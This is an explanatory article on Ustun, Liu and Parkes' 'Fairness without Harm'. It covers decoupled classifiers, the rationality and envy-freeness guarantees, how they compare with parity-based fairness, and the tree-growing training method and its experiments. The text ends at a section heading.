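# Decoupled Classifiers with Preference Guarantees: Ustun, Liu and Parkes on Fairness without Harm

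## Separate classifiers and the two guarantees

*Fairness without Harm*, by Berk Ustun, Yang Liu and David Parkes, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. It is about prediction models that treat people differently by sex, age, ethnicity or a similar trait. Its main setting is medicine, where clinics already record such traits and where it can be acceptable for a diagnostic model to use them. Ustun, Liu and Parkes require that each group do at least as well with its own classifier as it would with one that ignores group membership (rationality), and at least as well as it would with any other group's classifier (envy-freeness). Both conditions are variants of preference-based notions of fairness that Zafar and colleagues proposed in 2017.

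A classifier is a rule, learned from data, that gives each person one of two predictions, such as "has the disease" or "does not". A program learns the rule by searching a fixed family of rules for one that makes few mistakes on past cases with known outcomes. The most important family here is linear classifiers, which multiply each of the person's features by a weight, add up the results and predict the disease when the total passes a threshold.

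The data may contain group attributes (recorded categories such as sex or age band) as well as ordinary features such as test results. A developer can leave out the group attributes and train one "pooled" classifier on everybody, or split the data by group and train a separate "decoupled" classifier on each part.

The training error is the share of wrong predictions in the data used for training. The true error is the share in the whole population that the data came from, including patients nobody has examined yet. Developers can only estimate the true error, usually from cases they held back during training. The two errors can differ a lot. For example, a flexible rule fitted to 40 patients may pick up chance patterns in their data and predict poorly for the next 40, which is called overfitting.

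### Two groups with opposite patterns

Ustun and colleagues open with an invented dataset of 604 people in group A and 600 in group B. Each person has two yes-or-no features, so there are four possible combinations. In group A, 101 of the 151 people with neither feature are healthy, while in each of the other three combinations 101 of 151 are ill. Group B shows the reverse: 100 of the 150 people with neither feature are ill, and in each other combination 100 of 150 are healthy. (The original has only positive and negative labels; illness makes it easier to follow.)

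The best rule for A predicts illness whenever at least one feature is present, and the best rule for B predicts illness only when both are absent. Neither rule is very good, because about a third of each group does not fit the group's pattern, but no rule that uses only these two features can do better.

| Rule in use | Errors in A (of 604) | Errors in B (of 600) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's own classifier | 200 (33%) | 200 (33%) | 400 |
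| A's rule for everyone | 200 (33%) | 400 (67%) | 600 |
| B's rule for everyone | 404 (67%) | 200 (33%) | 604 |
| One rule with equal accuracy | 302 (50%) | 300 (50%) | 602 |

Pooled training picks the single rule with the fewest errors overall. That is A's rule, by a margin of only four errors (600 to 604). Ustun and colleagues call the result a "tyranny of the majority". For group B, the chosen rule is wrong twice as often as it is right, which makes it less accurate than a coin toss.

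Requiring the single rule to be equally accurate in both groups would close the gap, but it would lower A's accuracy by 17 percentage points and still leave B's 17 points below what its own classifier would achieve. Because the patterns are opposite, any rule that suits A on some combination of features fails B on it, and the two error rates always add up to about 100%. Equal accuracy therefore means a 50% error rate in each group, which a rule can reach by fitting A's pattern on two of the four combinations and B's on the other two. Whether equal accuracy ever justifies that loss depends on the model's purpose, and Ustun, Liu and Parkes think that in medicine it does not.

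### Why group membership as an extra input may not help

A single linear classifier often fails even when it is told which group each patient belongs to. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2018) give a clear example in *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning*, where one measurement predicts the outcome perfectly in both groups but in opposite directions. A positive value always means "yes" in the majority and "no" in the minority.

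A linear model has one weight for that measurement. The group attribute has its own weight, but this only adds a constant to the score of everyone in the group, which moves the group's threshold without reversing the direction of the measurement. If the measurement's weight is positive, high values count towards "yes" in both groups, which is right for the majority and wrong for the minority. The model then does best for the minority by moving its threshold so far that everyone in the group gets the same prediction, which is correct half the time if half of them have each outcome. If the weight is negative, the same problem affects the majority. So no single linear model beats 50% accuracy in both groups, although two separate linear classifiers would make no mistakes.

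Dwork and colleagues point out in a footnote that adding interaction terms to a linear model is equivalent to decoupling. These terms are extra features formed by multiplying the group attribute by each of the others, and they let every feature have a different weight in each group. Dwork and colleagues also proved that, for linear classifiers and for decision trees of limited size, there are populations in which the best single classifier, even with group membership as an input, errs at least 25 percentage points more often than the best decoupled set.

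A subtler version appears with several group attributes. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, construct a population of 101 people in which all 25 young men and all 25 older women have the condition, and none of the 24 young women or 27 older men do. A model without group attributes predicts "no" for everyone and makes 50 mistakes. A second model has one weight for sex and one for age. Because it adds these weights, the scores for young women and older men must have the same sum as the scores for young men and older women. If young men and older women both score above the threshold, at least one of the other two groups must too. The model makes the fewest mistakes by wrongly predicting "yes" for the 24 young women. Total errors fall from 50 to 24, but all 24 are now among young women, for whom the first model made no mistakes.

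### When a group has too little data

Decoupling is harder to justify when groups are small or similar than in the examples so far, which have plenty of data and groups that differ sharply. A group's own classifier learns from more relevant cases than the pooled one, but from fewer of them, and if the group is small, the lack of data can outweigh the gain in relevance. If the groups are also similar, the pooled classifier has more data about nearly the same pattern, and splitting discards most of it. The problem grows with the number of attributes, since sex, age band and ethnicity together divide the data into many small cells. For this reason, Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, regard training a classifier for every such cell as unrealistic.

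Dwork and colleagues had recognized this danger and proposed transfer learning, in which each group's classifier trains on the group's own data at full weight and on everyone else's at a reduced weight. They tested it on more than 40 public datasets, using an arbitrary binary feature as the sensitive attribute because they lacked real ones. With transfer learning, decoupling lowered the error on many datasets and raised it on fewer. Without transfer learning, a single model that took the group attribute as an input clearly outperformed the decoupled classifiers on a number of datasets. Ustun and colleagues conclude from the same experiments that a group may be harmed even with transfer learning.

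Decoupling has also had mixed results on medical images. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, trained a separate linear classifier for each group on a shared image-processing network. They measured performance by AUC, the chance (here in percent) that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. On a glaucoma dataset with nearly equal numbers of men and women, decoupling by sex raised the AUC of the worse-served sex from 80.5 to 84.2. On a skin-lesion dataset with unbalanced groups, decoupling by age lowered the worst group's AUC from 75.1 to 73.7. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to the balance of the groups, which fits the argument above, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

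Decoupling may therefore help or harm any given group. Ustun and colleagues add to the earlier work by specifying what must be true for a group to count as better off.

### Rationality and envy-freeness

Call the smallest groups that the recorded attributes define atomic groups; with sex and two age bands there are four, such as older women. For an atomic group *z*, write R_z(h) for the true error of a classifier *h* among the members of *z*. Let h_z be the classifier assigned to *z*, and h_0 the pooled classifier. The preference guarantees are then:

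- **Rationality:** R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h_0) for every atomic group *z*.
- **Envy-freeness:** R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h_z′) for every pair of atomic groups *z* and *z′*.

Both inequalities compare classifiers on the same group. Neither compares A's error with B's, so a model may satisfy both and still be far more accurate for one group than for another.

The guarantees are demanding because they apply to true error rather than training error. Suppose a program finds, for each group, the classifier in the family that makes the fewest mistakes on that group's training data. The pooled classifier and the other groups' classifiers belong to the same family, so none of them can make fewer mistakes on that data. Both inequalities therefore hold automatically on the training data, even for a group of ten people whose classifier is useless for new members of the group.

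Checking atomic groups matters because several of them may share a classifier. A developer with little data on young women might train one classifier for all women. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it lowers the error rate of 900 older women by 3 percentage points and raises that of 100 young women by 10. The error rate for women as a whole falls by 1.7 points, so a check on that group would pass, but a check on atomic groups would fail because young women are worse off. Ustun and colleagues describe the looser check as open to gerrymandering and mention it only as a fallback when data are too scarce for the strict one.

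It helps to have a single number for how much a group benefits. The gain of group *z* from its assigned classifier over some alternative is

R_z(alternative) − R_z(assigned),

which is positive when the assigned classifier is better. The guarantees hold when no gain is negative, and a negative gain is a violation. (The 2019 paper appears to print this difference the other way round while still requiring it to be at least zero, which taken literally would demand that every group get the worse classifier. Its verbal definitions leave no doubt about the intent, and Suriyakumar and colleagues use the consistent sign.) In the example of groups A and B, decoupling gives B a gain of 33 points over the pooled classifier. A's gain is exactly zero, since the pooled classifier already was A's rule, and rationality allows that.

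On real data, using group attributes can help some groups and harm others. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a model to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnea, with sex and age band as inputs, and compared it with one without those inputs. Adding them lowered overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%. For women under 30, it fell from 38.1% to 26.8%, a gain of 11.3 points. But training error rose from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30 and from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60, gains of −2.8 and −2.6 points.

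In the abstract of their conference talk, Ustun and colleagues tie rationality to the medical ethics principle "do no harm" and envy-freeness to "do the best". The match is good for rationality but looser for envy-freeness, which compares a group's classifier only with those that other groups have. In the example of A and B, suppose a single linear model takes the group attribute as an input. The rule with the fewest errors keeps A's error rate at 33% and predicts "healthy" for everyone in B, which is wrong for 250 of 600, or 42%. B would do worse under the pooled classifier or A's version of the model, so both guarantees hold even though B could have had an error rate of 33%.

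### What the guarantees mean for disclosure

Ustun and colleagues also interpret the guarantees to mean that a majority of each group would choose the assigned classifier if they could. But the inequalities concern a group's average, and as Cai and colleagues note, they do not require every individual to prefer the assigned classifier. Two classifiers may well give most people the same prediction. A lower error rate implies that, among members for whom only one classifier is right, at least half do better with the assigned one.

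The idea of choice matters in practice because many medical models rely on information that patients report. The Denver HIV Risk Score, for example, uses age, gender, race and sexual practices. Rationality means that patients could not lower their expected error by withholding their group and receiving the pooled classifier's prediction. Envy-freeness means that they also could not lower it by misstating their group and receiving the prediction meant for another. Suriyakumar and colleagues state formally that, under both guarantees, truthful reporting gives each person the best expected performance. Where a guarantee fails, some patients provide personal information and receive worse predictions in return.

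The proposition assumes that people want accurate predictions. Usually they do, but a patient hoping for a transplant may prefer a model that overstates the risk of organ failure. The proposition also ignores the drawbacks of disclosure. In *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) model a person's decision as the benefit of reporting minus its drawbacks, which never shrink as the person reveals more. A gain of zero satisfies the 2019 guarantees, but it gives someone who minds revealing their HIV status even slightly a reason not to report it. Joren and colleagues therefore require a strict improvement for each additional piece of information a person reports.

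## Fairness as preference compared with fairness as parity

Many methods for fair machine learning aim at parity, the requirement that some quantity, such as accuracy or the rate of favourable decisions, be equal across groups. Ustun and colleagues argue that medicine calls for a different standard. Their argument has three steps:

1. Medicine should do the best it can for patients and should not harm them.
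2. Groups of patients benefit from more accurate predictions.
3. A model may therefore treat groups differently, provided that rationality and envy-freeness hold.

### What counts as harm in medicine

The two principles come from a standard textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which also lists respect for autonomy and justice. Justice concerns how benefits and burdens fall on different people, so a hospital may have reason to care about a gap between groups even when both gain. The guarantees set only a minimum, so a developer who finds several sets of classifiers that meet it can choose among them on other grounds, including the gap between groups. Ustun and colleagues suggest, for example, choosing the set with the lowest error for the worst-served group.

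Harm also has to be measured against a baseline, and for rationality that baseline is the pooled classifier, not the judgement of a doctor who uses no model. If the pooled classifier serves a group as badly as it served group B in the earlier example, a slightly better classifier can pass and still be less accurate than a coin toss. The comparison is suited to judging whether patients gain by telling a clinic their group once it has decided to use a model, but deciding whether to use a model at all requires separate evidence.

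### Lower errors and equal errors

Preference guarantees and parity do not imply each other. Suppose two groups each have an error rate of 20% with the pooled classifier. Their own classifiers lower it to 5% and 19%, and each group would do worse with the other's. Both preference guarantees hold, but the groups' error rates now differ by 14 points. If each group's own classifier instead had an error rate of 22%, parity would hold, but both groups would be worse off than with the pooled classifier.

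Such gaps are common. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that models that maximize performance for every subgroup do not usually perform equally well for all of them, because the best achievable performance depends on how features and outcomes are distributed within each subgroup. For instance, a symptom that clearly marks a disease in young patients may have many other causes in older ones, so a classifier that relies on the symptom cannot perform as well for older patients as for young ones.

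A developer who wants to close the 14-point gap can look for better information about the second group. If there is none, the only way to reach equality is to raise the first group's error from 5% to 19%. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down" and argue that many current fairness measures lead to it. In one of their examples, a cancer screening system can equalize the share of cancers it finds in each group by missing more in the group it used to serve better.

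An experiment in *Fairness With Minimal Harm* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2019) contains a case of levelling down. The researchers trained a neural network to predict from clinical notes whether intensive-care patients would die, and compared its accuracy across eight groups defined by age, race and whether the patient survived. To balance parity against avoiding harm, they looked for the classifier with the smallest gap between groups among those for which no group's error could fall without another's rising. When they then applied a standard adjustment to equalize the groups further, the largest gap in accuracy shrank from 17.1 to 13.1 points, but average accuracy fell in all eight groups, by between 0.1 and 11.8 points. The smallest falls are well within the noise, but no group's average accuracy improved.

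### The case for parity

Ustun and colleagues accept parity for hiring and sentencing, where a model that treats or affects groups differently may wrongfully discriminate. Job applicants compete for the same positions, whereas diagnosing women more accurately does not make men worse off. In sentencing, a mistaken high-risk score harms a person who would not have reoffended, for the sake of public safety. If such mistakes fall mainly on one group, its members have a complaint even if the model makes fewer mistakes about them than a pooled model would.

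US employment guidelines from 1978 include a loose form of parity. Under their "four-fifths" rule of thumb, an employer may be liable for discrimination if one group's hiring rate is less than four fifths of another's. An employer that hires 30% of the men who apply and 21% of the women would fail this test, because 21 is 70% of 30.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, ask when equal rates of favourable decisions are morally required. They distinguish a person's innate potential, the abilities the person has developed, and the record an employer sees. Unequal schooling can leave potential undeveloped, and a CV can understate ability. This suggests a simple rule that equal hiring rates should be enforced if, and only if, the differences in applicants' records come from injustice or faulty measurement. Hertweck and colleagues find the rule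 attractive but give two counterexamples. They conclude that knowing where the differences come from is not enough to decide whether equal rates are required.

Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, hold that a predictive model can be unjust regardless of the decisions people base on it. In their view, a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. They argue that medical research, cameras and censuses have long worked better for people who are better off, and that developers should help correct this. They are much less troubled by performance gaps between groups that have an innocent statistical cause.

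Lazar and Stone's principle does not require levelling down, but it does require more than the preference guarantees. Suppose that the group with the 19% error rate is disadvantaged. The developer could reduce its error rate to 10% by spending more of the research budget on data about its members, but the other group's would rise from 5% to 6%. Lazar and Stone would presumably call the original model unjust, although it satisfies both guarantees. The guarantees permit the change, since both groups would still do far better than with the pooled classifier, but they give the developer no reason to make it.

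### Accurate predictions or favourable ones

The step from better predictions to better-off patients depends on what a group wants. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, who introduced the preference-based approach, assumed that groups want favourable decisions, such as a loan or release on bail. Write B_z(h) for the share of group *z* that receives the favourable decision from classifier *h*. Their two conditions are:

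- **Preferred treatment:** B_z(h_z) ≥ B_z(h_z′) for every pair of groups *z* and *z′*. No group would get more favourable decisions from another group's classifier.
- **Preferred impact:** B_z(h_z) ≥ B_z(h_par) for every group *z*, where h_par is a classifier that gives all groups the same share of favourable decisions. No group does worse than it would under parity.

| Condition | What the group compares | With which alternative |
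|---|---|---|
| Preferred treatment | Share of favourable decisions | Another group's classifier |
| Preferred impact | Share of favourable decisions | A classifier that satisfies parity |
| Envy-freeness | Error rate | Another group's classifier |
| Rationality | Error rate | The pooled classifier |

Preferred impact keeps some of parity's protection, because each group must do at least as well as it would under parity. If a bank could satisfy parity by lending to 40% of each group, it may instead lend to 60% of one and 40% of the other, but not to 60% and 35%. Zafar and colleagues compare this to bargaining, where two parties divide the gains above a fallback that either can insist on. Rationality's fallback is the pooled classifier, which is less protective because it may serve a group badly. Zafar and colleagues also concede that parity may be the right goal in some cases.

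The classifier that gives a group the most favourable decisions may not be the most accurate. Suppose 40 of 100 defendants would reoffend if released. One classifier rates everyone correctly, so 60 get a low-risk score. Another gives all 100 a low-risk score and is wrong about 40. The group prefers the first classifier if it judges by error rate, but the second if it judges by share of favourable decisions. Zafar and colleagues mention a variant that counts favourable decisions only among people who would not reoffend, and the two classifiers tie on that measure. This variant leaves out the other 40 defendants' wish to go free, which a court has no duty to satisfy.

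Ustun and colleagues draw their ethical argument from medicine, but only two of the five datasets on which they tested their method are medical. Two others concern reoffending and one concerns income. The reoffending datasets fit that argument especially poorly, because they name sentencing as a setting for parity. The experiments can still show whether the training method works on such data, but they give no reason to think that defendants would choose the classifiers it produces.

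Patients have a much clearer interest in accuracy, though not always in the plain error rate. As Mittelstadt and colleagues note, a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm. In the intensive-care experiment, an ordinary classifier recognized 21% to 33% of the deaths, depending on the patients' age and race, while one designed by Martinez and colleagues recognized 73% to 83%. It did so by raising many more false alarms about patients who survived. Since most patients survive, its overall accuracy was 11 to 17 percentage points lower in each of the four groups defined by age and race. Judged by error rate, the new classifier would violate rationality for all four groups, even though a hospital trying to find patients in danger might well prefer it.

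A simple remedy for this problem is to give each kind of mistake a weight, such as ten for a missed death and one for a false alarm. The inequalities keep their form, but someone has to choose the weights, and members of the same group may disagree about them.

### Biased labels

Any error rate depends on which labels are treated as correct. A dataset on reoffending typically records new arrests or charges, which also depend on where the police patrol and whom they stop. Take a group of 100 people, of whom 30 commit new offences and are arrested, while another 10 are arrested without having done anything. A classifier trained on this group alone might learn to flag all 40. A pooled classifier, trained mostly on people whom the police treat differently, might flag only the 30 who reoffended. Measured against the arrest records, the group's own classifier makes no mistakes and the pooled one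 makes 10, so rationality appears to hold. But the group is worse off with its own classifier, because it wrongly flags the 10 people who did nothing.

Decoupling is especially vulnerable to this kind of bias because it lets a classifier learn errors specific to one group's records. Similarly, in medicine, Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that spending on care is a biased proxy for illness, because someone with poor access to doctors may have low medical costs and still be very ill.

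Requiring equal accuracy would not help, since it relies on the same records. Requiring equal rates of favourable decisions does not depend on recorded outcomes, which is an advantage where those outcomes are suspect. But this kind of parity also ignores real differences between groups, such as different rates of a disease. That is hard to justify in diagnosis, where a biopsy or a sleep study can often confirm the label.

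### What a group's preference means for its members

Ustun and colleagues say that a majority would choose its assigned classifier, but this majority can be a small part of the group. Suppose that among 100 people, the assigned classifier corrects 10 of the pooled classifier's mistakes and makes 8 new ones. The 10 people who gain are a majority only of the 18 whom the choice affects.

One can defend the claim by asking what people would choose before they know their own results. For a member who knows only their group, the assigned classifier's expected error is two percentage points lower, so on that information everyone should choose it. But people often know more. If most of the 8 are heavy smokers, a heavy smoker in the group can foresee that the pooled classifier would probably do better for them. The reason for checking atomic groups also applies to smokers, except that smoking is a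 feature in the data and not a group attribute.

Economists who study fair division usually apply preference-based fairness to individuals rather than groups. In *Envy-Free Classification*, Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) do the same for classifiers, requiring that each person value their own outcome at least as much as the outcome anyone else receives. They object to group-level standards because the result can be "patently unfair to individuals". Their main application is advertising, where tastes differ. Bob may get a credit card with higher fees than Alice's and have no complaint, if its rewards suit him better.

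The individual standard becomes unworkable when everyone wants the same thing. If all applicants want a loan, a bank that makes definite yes-or-no decisions can meet the standard only by approving everyone or no one. Diagnosis poses a similar problem, even though patients want different predictions. An ill person classified as healthy would prefer the prediction given to anyone classified as ill. A classifier that makes both predictions can therefore avoid envy only by making no mistakes.

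In *Preference-Informed Fairness*, Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019) propose a compromise. Similarly qualified people should get similar outcomes, unless the person treated differently likes the result at least as much. In their example, a university assigns students to job interviews. A student with poor grades may envy a strong student's interview, but that hardly makes the assignment unfair. The standard requires a measure of how similar any two people are for the purpose at hand, which may be hard to agree on.

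Another objection is that a dishonest bank could exploit the comparison that both Zafar and colleagues and Ustun and colleagues use, which asks how a group would fare under another group's classifier. Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah (2020) show how in *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*. Suppose two groups deserve loans equally, and the bank approves everyone in one and nobody in the other. The bank can build the favoured group's classifier to recognize members of the other group from their other features and refuse them too. The rejected group then gains nothing by switching classifiers, so envy-freeness holds.

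The trick would normally violate rationality, because a pooled classifier trained to make few mistakes would approve many deserving members of the rejected group and so give that group a lower error rate. It would also violate preferred impact, provided that the parity classifier approves anyone. Hossain and colleagues instead compare outcomes directly, requiring that members of a group value their own outcomes, on average, at least as much as those of the other group. When everyone wants a loan, applying this requirement in both directions is equivalent to parity, because the two groups must have equal approval rates.

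### Learning the groups from other features

If race, sex and age are a crude guide to which classifier a person needs, a program might find better groups by itself. Cai and colleagues propose a method for this, partly because privacy rules can keep such attributes out of the data. A neural network sorts people into groups by their other features while each group's classifier trains. The training favours groupings in which each group does better with its own classifier than with the pooled one or another group's. Because the network tended to put most people into a single group, they added a penalty for unequal group sizes.

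They tested the method on five datasets about income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing, comparing it with separate classifiers for two groups split by one attribute. For each person in the test data, they checked whether the assigned classifier was wrong while another available one was right. This happened to about 7% to 21% of people with the one-attribute split, depending on the dataset, and to 2% to 13% with two learned groups. The share was lower with the learned groups on four of the five datasets.

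These percentages are based on the best of three classifiers chosen in hindsight, and even two equally good classifiers will disagree about some people, so the percentages do not measure the share of people whom a better rule could have served. The overall accuracies are more informative. On all five datasets, the classifiers split by one attribute were less accurate than the pooled classifier, by 0.1 to 4.8 points. Overall accuracy cannot fall unless at least one group does worse, so on average some group did worse with decoupling in every dataset, although the smallest difference is well within the variation between runs. The classifiers for learned groups were 0.6 to 3.5 points more accurate than the pooled one.

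Learning the groups, however, changes whom the guarantees cover. On one of the reoffending datasets, non-white men under 45 made up a larger share of one learned group, and non-white women aged 25 to 45 a larger share of the other, although the network had no access to race or sex. The learned groups only partly matched these demographic groups. Rationality and envy-freeness now apply to the groups the network forms, so women over 60, for example, could be spread across both and do worse than with the pooled classifier without either guarantee being violated.

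## How the classifiers are trained and how they performed

Ustun and colleagues keep the recorded groups and use a program to choose which get their own classifier and which share one. Either choice can harm a group, so the program grows a tree of increasingly fine groups, as decision-tree methods do, and then uses held-out data to discard versions that appear to harm a group.

### Why counting mistakes secures the guarantees on training data

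Both guarantees hold on the training data when each group's classifier makes the fewest possible mistakes on that group's data, because the pooled classifier and the other groups' classifiers were all available choices. This argument works only if training minimizes the 0-1 loss, which is one for every mistake and zero for every correct prediction. Most methods instead minimize a smoother surrogate loss, which is much faster to minimize. Logistic regression, the usual choice for clinical prediction, penalizes a mistake more the further the patient's score is on the wrong side of the threshold. At a distance *s*, the penalty is ln(1 + e^*s*).

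Suppose one rule misclassifies a single unusual patient by a distance of 10, and another misclassifies three patients by a distance of 1 each. The penalty is 10.0 for the single mistake and 3.9 for the three together. If the penalties for everyone else are similar, logistic regression selects the rule with three mistakes. If the pooled classifier makes only one mistake on the group, the group would be better off with it, even on the data used to train the group's own classifier.

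Even with 0-1 loss, the argument applies only to groups that have their own classifier. If young and older women share a classifier, young women may do worse than with the pooled classifier even on the training data. Suriyakumar and colleagues give a more general condition. A personalized model satisfies both guarantees on training data if it does as well for every atomic group as a classifier fitted to that group alone. A shared classifier often does not meet this condition.

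### Finding the rule with the fewest mistakes

Minimizing 0-1 loss is hard because a small change to a weight usually alters no prediction at all, so the program gets no hint about which direction is better. Ustun and colleagues use an integer program, an optimization problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Let *x_i* be the features of patient *i*, let *y_i* be +1 if the patient is ill and −1 if healthy, and let *w* be the weights, including one for the threshold. The unknown *l_i* is 1 if the rule gets the patient wrong and 0 otherwise. In slightly simplified form, the program minimizes the sum of all the *l_i*, subject to

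y_i (w · x_i) ≥ γ − M_i l_i for every patient *i*.

Here γ is a tiny margin, such as 0.0001, and M_i is a large constant. If *l_i* is 0, the patient's score has to lie on the correct side of the threshold. Setting *l_i* to 1 removes that requirement but counts as one mistake. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any predictions, so the program fixes the sum of their absolute values at one, which limits how large M_i needs to be.

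A further constraint speeds up the search. When two patients have identical features and opposite outcomes, every rule gets exactly one of them wrong. Encoding this fact raises the solver's lower bound on the number of mistakes, so it can prove sooner that it has found the best rule.

The search could take impractically long in the worst case, but Ustun and colleagues often reached a proven optimum within minutes. They also suggest starting each group's search from the pooled classifier, so that the result makes no more training mistakes than the pooled classifier even if the developer stops the search early. Stopping early doesn't guarantee envy-freeness, because another group's classifier might perform better on the group than the best one found so far.

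### Growing the tree

The program builds the tree in these steps:

1. Train the pooled classifier on everyone.
2. Take each current group and try splitting it by each attribute that has not yet served to form it. Skip any split that leaves a part with too little data.
3. Train a classifier for each part.
4. Compute a "violation score" for each resulting tree, and keep the split with the lowest score.
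5. Record the tree and return to step 2, until no permitted split remains.

The developer decides how much data is enough. Ustun and colleagues suggest that each part contain, as a bare minimum, one case of each outcome and as many cases as features. With fewer cases than features, a linear rule can usually fit the training data perfectly, whatever the outcomes are.

With groups defined by sex and two age bands, the program might first split everyone by sex and then split the men by age. That gives three classifiers for four atomic groups, one each for young men, older men and all women. A last step would split the women by age too. The program would record four trees: the pooled classifier, the split by sex, the tree with three classifiers and the full split.

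These two attributes allow eight divisions, but only the four recorded ones reach the later check on held-out data. The program also trains and scores the split by age alone and the split by sex with only the women divided by age, but it drops both for splits with lower scores. Because it splits by sex first, it never tries the remaining two, such as one classifier for all young people and separate ones for older men and older women. This shortcut saves much computation when there are more attributes, but it can miss a better division.

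The violation score has one term for each comparison that the guarantees require between an atomic group's assigned classifier and an alternative. Each term is

4 exp(−n_z Δ² / 2),

where n_z is the number of training cases in group *z* and Δ is the difference in training error between the two classifiers. The term shrinks as the group or the difference grows. For a difference of 10 percentage points, it is 0.03 in a group of 1,000 and 1.47 in a group of 200.

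Ustun and colleagues derive the score as an upper limit on the probability that the tree violates a guarantee in the population. For small groups this limit exceeds one, so the score is useful only for ranking the splits. Because the formula squares the difference, a group that does 10 points worse with its assigned classifier adds as little to the score as one that does 10 points better. Unlike a group with its own optimal classifier, a group that shares one can do worse even on training data. The score may therefore favour a tree that harms such a group, and held-out data are needed to detect the harm.

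### Discarding trees that appear to harm a group

The program then tests every recorded tree on data not used in training. It compares each atomic group's assigned classifier with the pooled one and with every other classifier in the tree. For the tree with three classifiers, this means four tests of rationality and eight of envy-freeness.

Each comparison uses an exact McNemar test, which counts only the people on whom one classifier is right and the other is wrong. Suppose the held-out data include 100 older women, 20 of whom fall into this group. The shared women's classifier is wrong about 13 of the 20 and the pooled classifier is wrong about the other 7, so the women's classifier has an error rate 6 points higher in this sample. If both were equally accurate in the population, either would be equally likely to be the wrong one in each of the 20 cases, and the women's classifier would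 be wrong in 13 or more of them about 13% of the time. At a 10% significance level, that is too little evidence of harm to discard the tree.

The actual standard is stricter, because running many tests will produce some false alarms. Ustun and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 12 tests, each must be significant at about the 0.8% level. The program would then discard the tree only if the women's classifier were wrong in at least 16 of the 20 cases, which would put its error rate at least 12 points above the pooled classifier's. The number of tests equals the number of atomic groups times the number of classifiers, so the program requires the strongest evidence of harm to discard the finest trees, which have the least data per classifier.

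The procedure thus treats a split as harmless unless the data show otherwise. Ustun and colleagues call this an "optimistic viewpoint" and justify it by the guarantee on training data. That guarantee is a weak justification for small groups, because a useless classifier can fit their training data well, and it does not apply to groups that share a classifier. For cases where the groups may all follow the same pattern, they suggest the reverse test, which accepts a split only if the data show that it helps. A hospital committed to "do no harm" might prefer the reverse test in general, but with small groups that test would seldom allow a split.

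McNemar's test is a reasonable tool for comparing two finished classifiers. In simulations and experiments, Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, found that the test rarely indicates a difference where none exists. But it does not measure how much the classifiers would change if they were trained on a different sample.

From the remaining trees, the program chooses the one that minimizes an objective set by the developer. This can be the error rate of the worst-served group, as in the experiments below, or the error rate of the whole population. In the second case, the developer can reweight groups that are over- or underrepresented in the data. The pooled classifier trivially satisfies both guarantees, so it is always available as a fallback.

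### The experiments

Ustun and colleagues tested the procedure on five datasets, which cover income ("adult"), sleep apnea ("apnea"), lung cancer ("cancer"), reoffending in general ("arrest") and violent reoffending ("violent"). They set aside 25% of each dataset as a test set. The tree procedure used a third of the remaining records to decide which trees to discard, which left half of each dataset for training.

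Ustun, Liu and Parkes also made sure each group had a minimum number of records, and corrected imbalances between the two outcomes within groups. Suriyakumar and colleagues later did something similar, to avoid what they call "trivial" violations caused by the imbalance. As a result, the error rates describe rebalanced groups, and a clinic's patients may have a very different mix of outcomes.

Ustun and colleagues compared four methods: the tree procedure with 0-1 loss (the full method), the same procedure with logistic regression, separate logistic regressions without a tree, and the method of Zafar and colleagues, which trains all the groups' classifiers together using a surrogate loss. The two methods without a tree cannot select which attributes to use, so the researchers reported results for each with all attributes and with the single attribute that gave the best overall accuracy on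 the test set.

A violation here is a comparison in which a group would do significantly better with the pooled classifier or another group's classifier than with its own, based on a McNemar test on the test set at the 10% level.

| Method | Adult | Apnea | Arrest | Cancer | Violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with 0-1 loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree with logistic regression | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
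| Separate logistic regressions, all attributes | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Separate logistic regressions, one attribute | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Zafar and colleagues' method, all attributes | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Zafar and colleagues' method, one attribute | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The full method had no detected violations on any dataset. The logistic tree, which differs from it only in how the classifiers are trained, had five. Separate logistic regressions with all attributes also had five, so growing and pruning a tree did not by itself reduce the number. The full method's 0-1 trees used 23 classifiers across the five datasets, while the logistic trees used 19, so the 0-1 trees did not avoid violations by having fewer classifiers and therefore fewer chances for envy.

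Results on the income data, whose 12 atomic groups come from gender, immigrant status and marital status, support the same explanation. With all three attributes, Zafar and colleagues' method violated envy-freeness even on the training data. Such violations can't occur when groups have their own classifiers trained with 0-1 loss. Ustun and colleagues attribute violations on the training data to groups with few cases and to outliers, like the unusual patient in the example above. When the method split the data by gender alone, violations appeared among the smaller groups within each gender. Some of the method's seven violations may also reflect a different aim, since Zafar and colleagues designed it around favourable decisions and not error rates.

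Still, five violations against none is a small difference to base a conclusion on. The two trees differ on four datasets, and 0-1 loss does better on all four. If the methods were equally good, that would happen about one time in 16. Dietterich warns that counting wins this way ignores the uncertainty in each comparison, and here each result depends on a few significance tests.

### How much the groups gained

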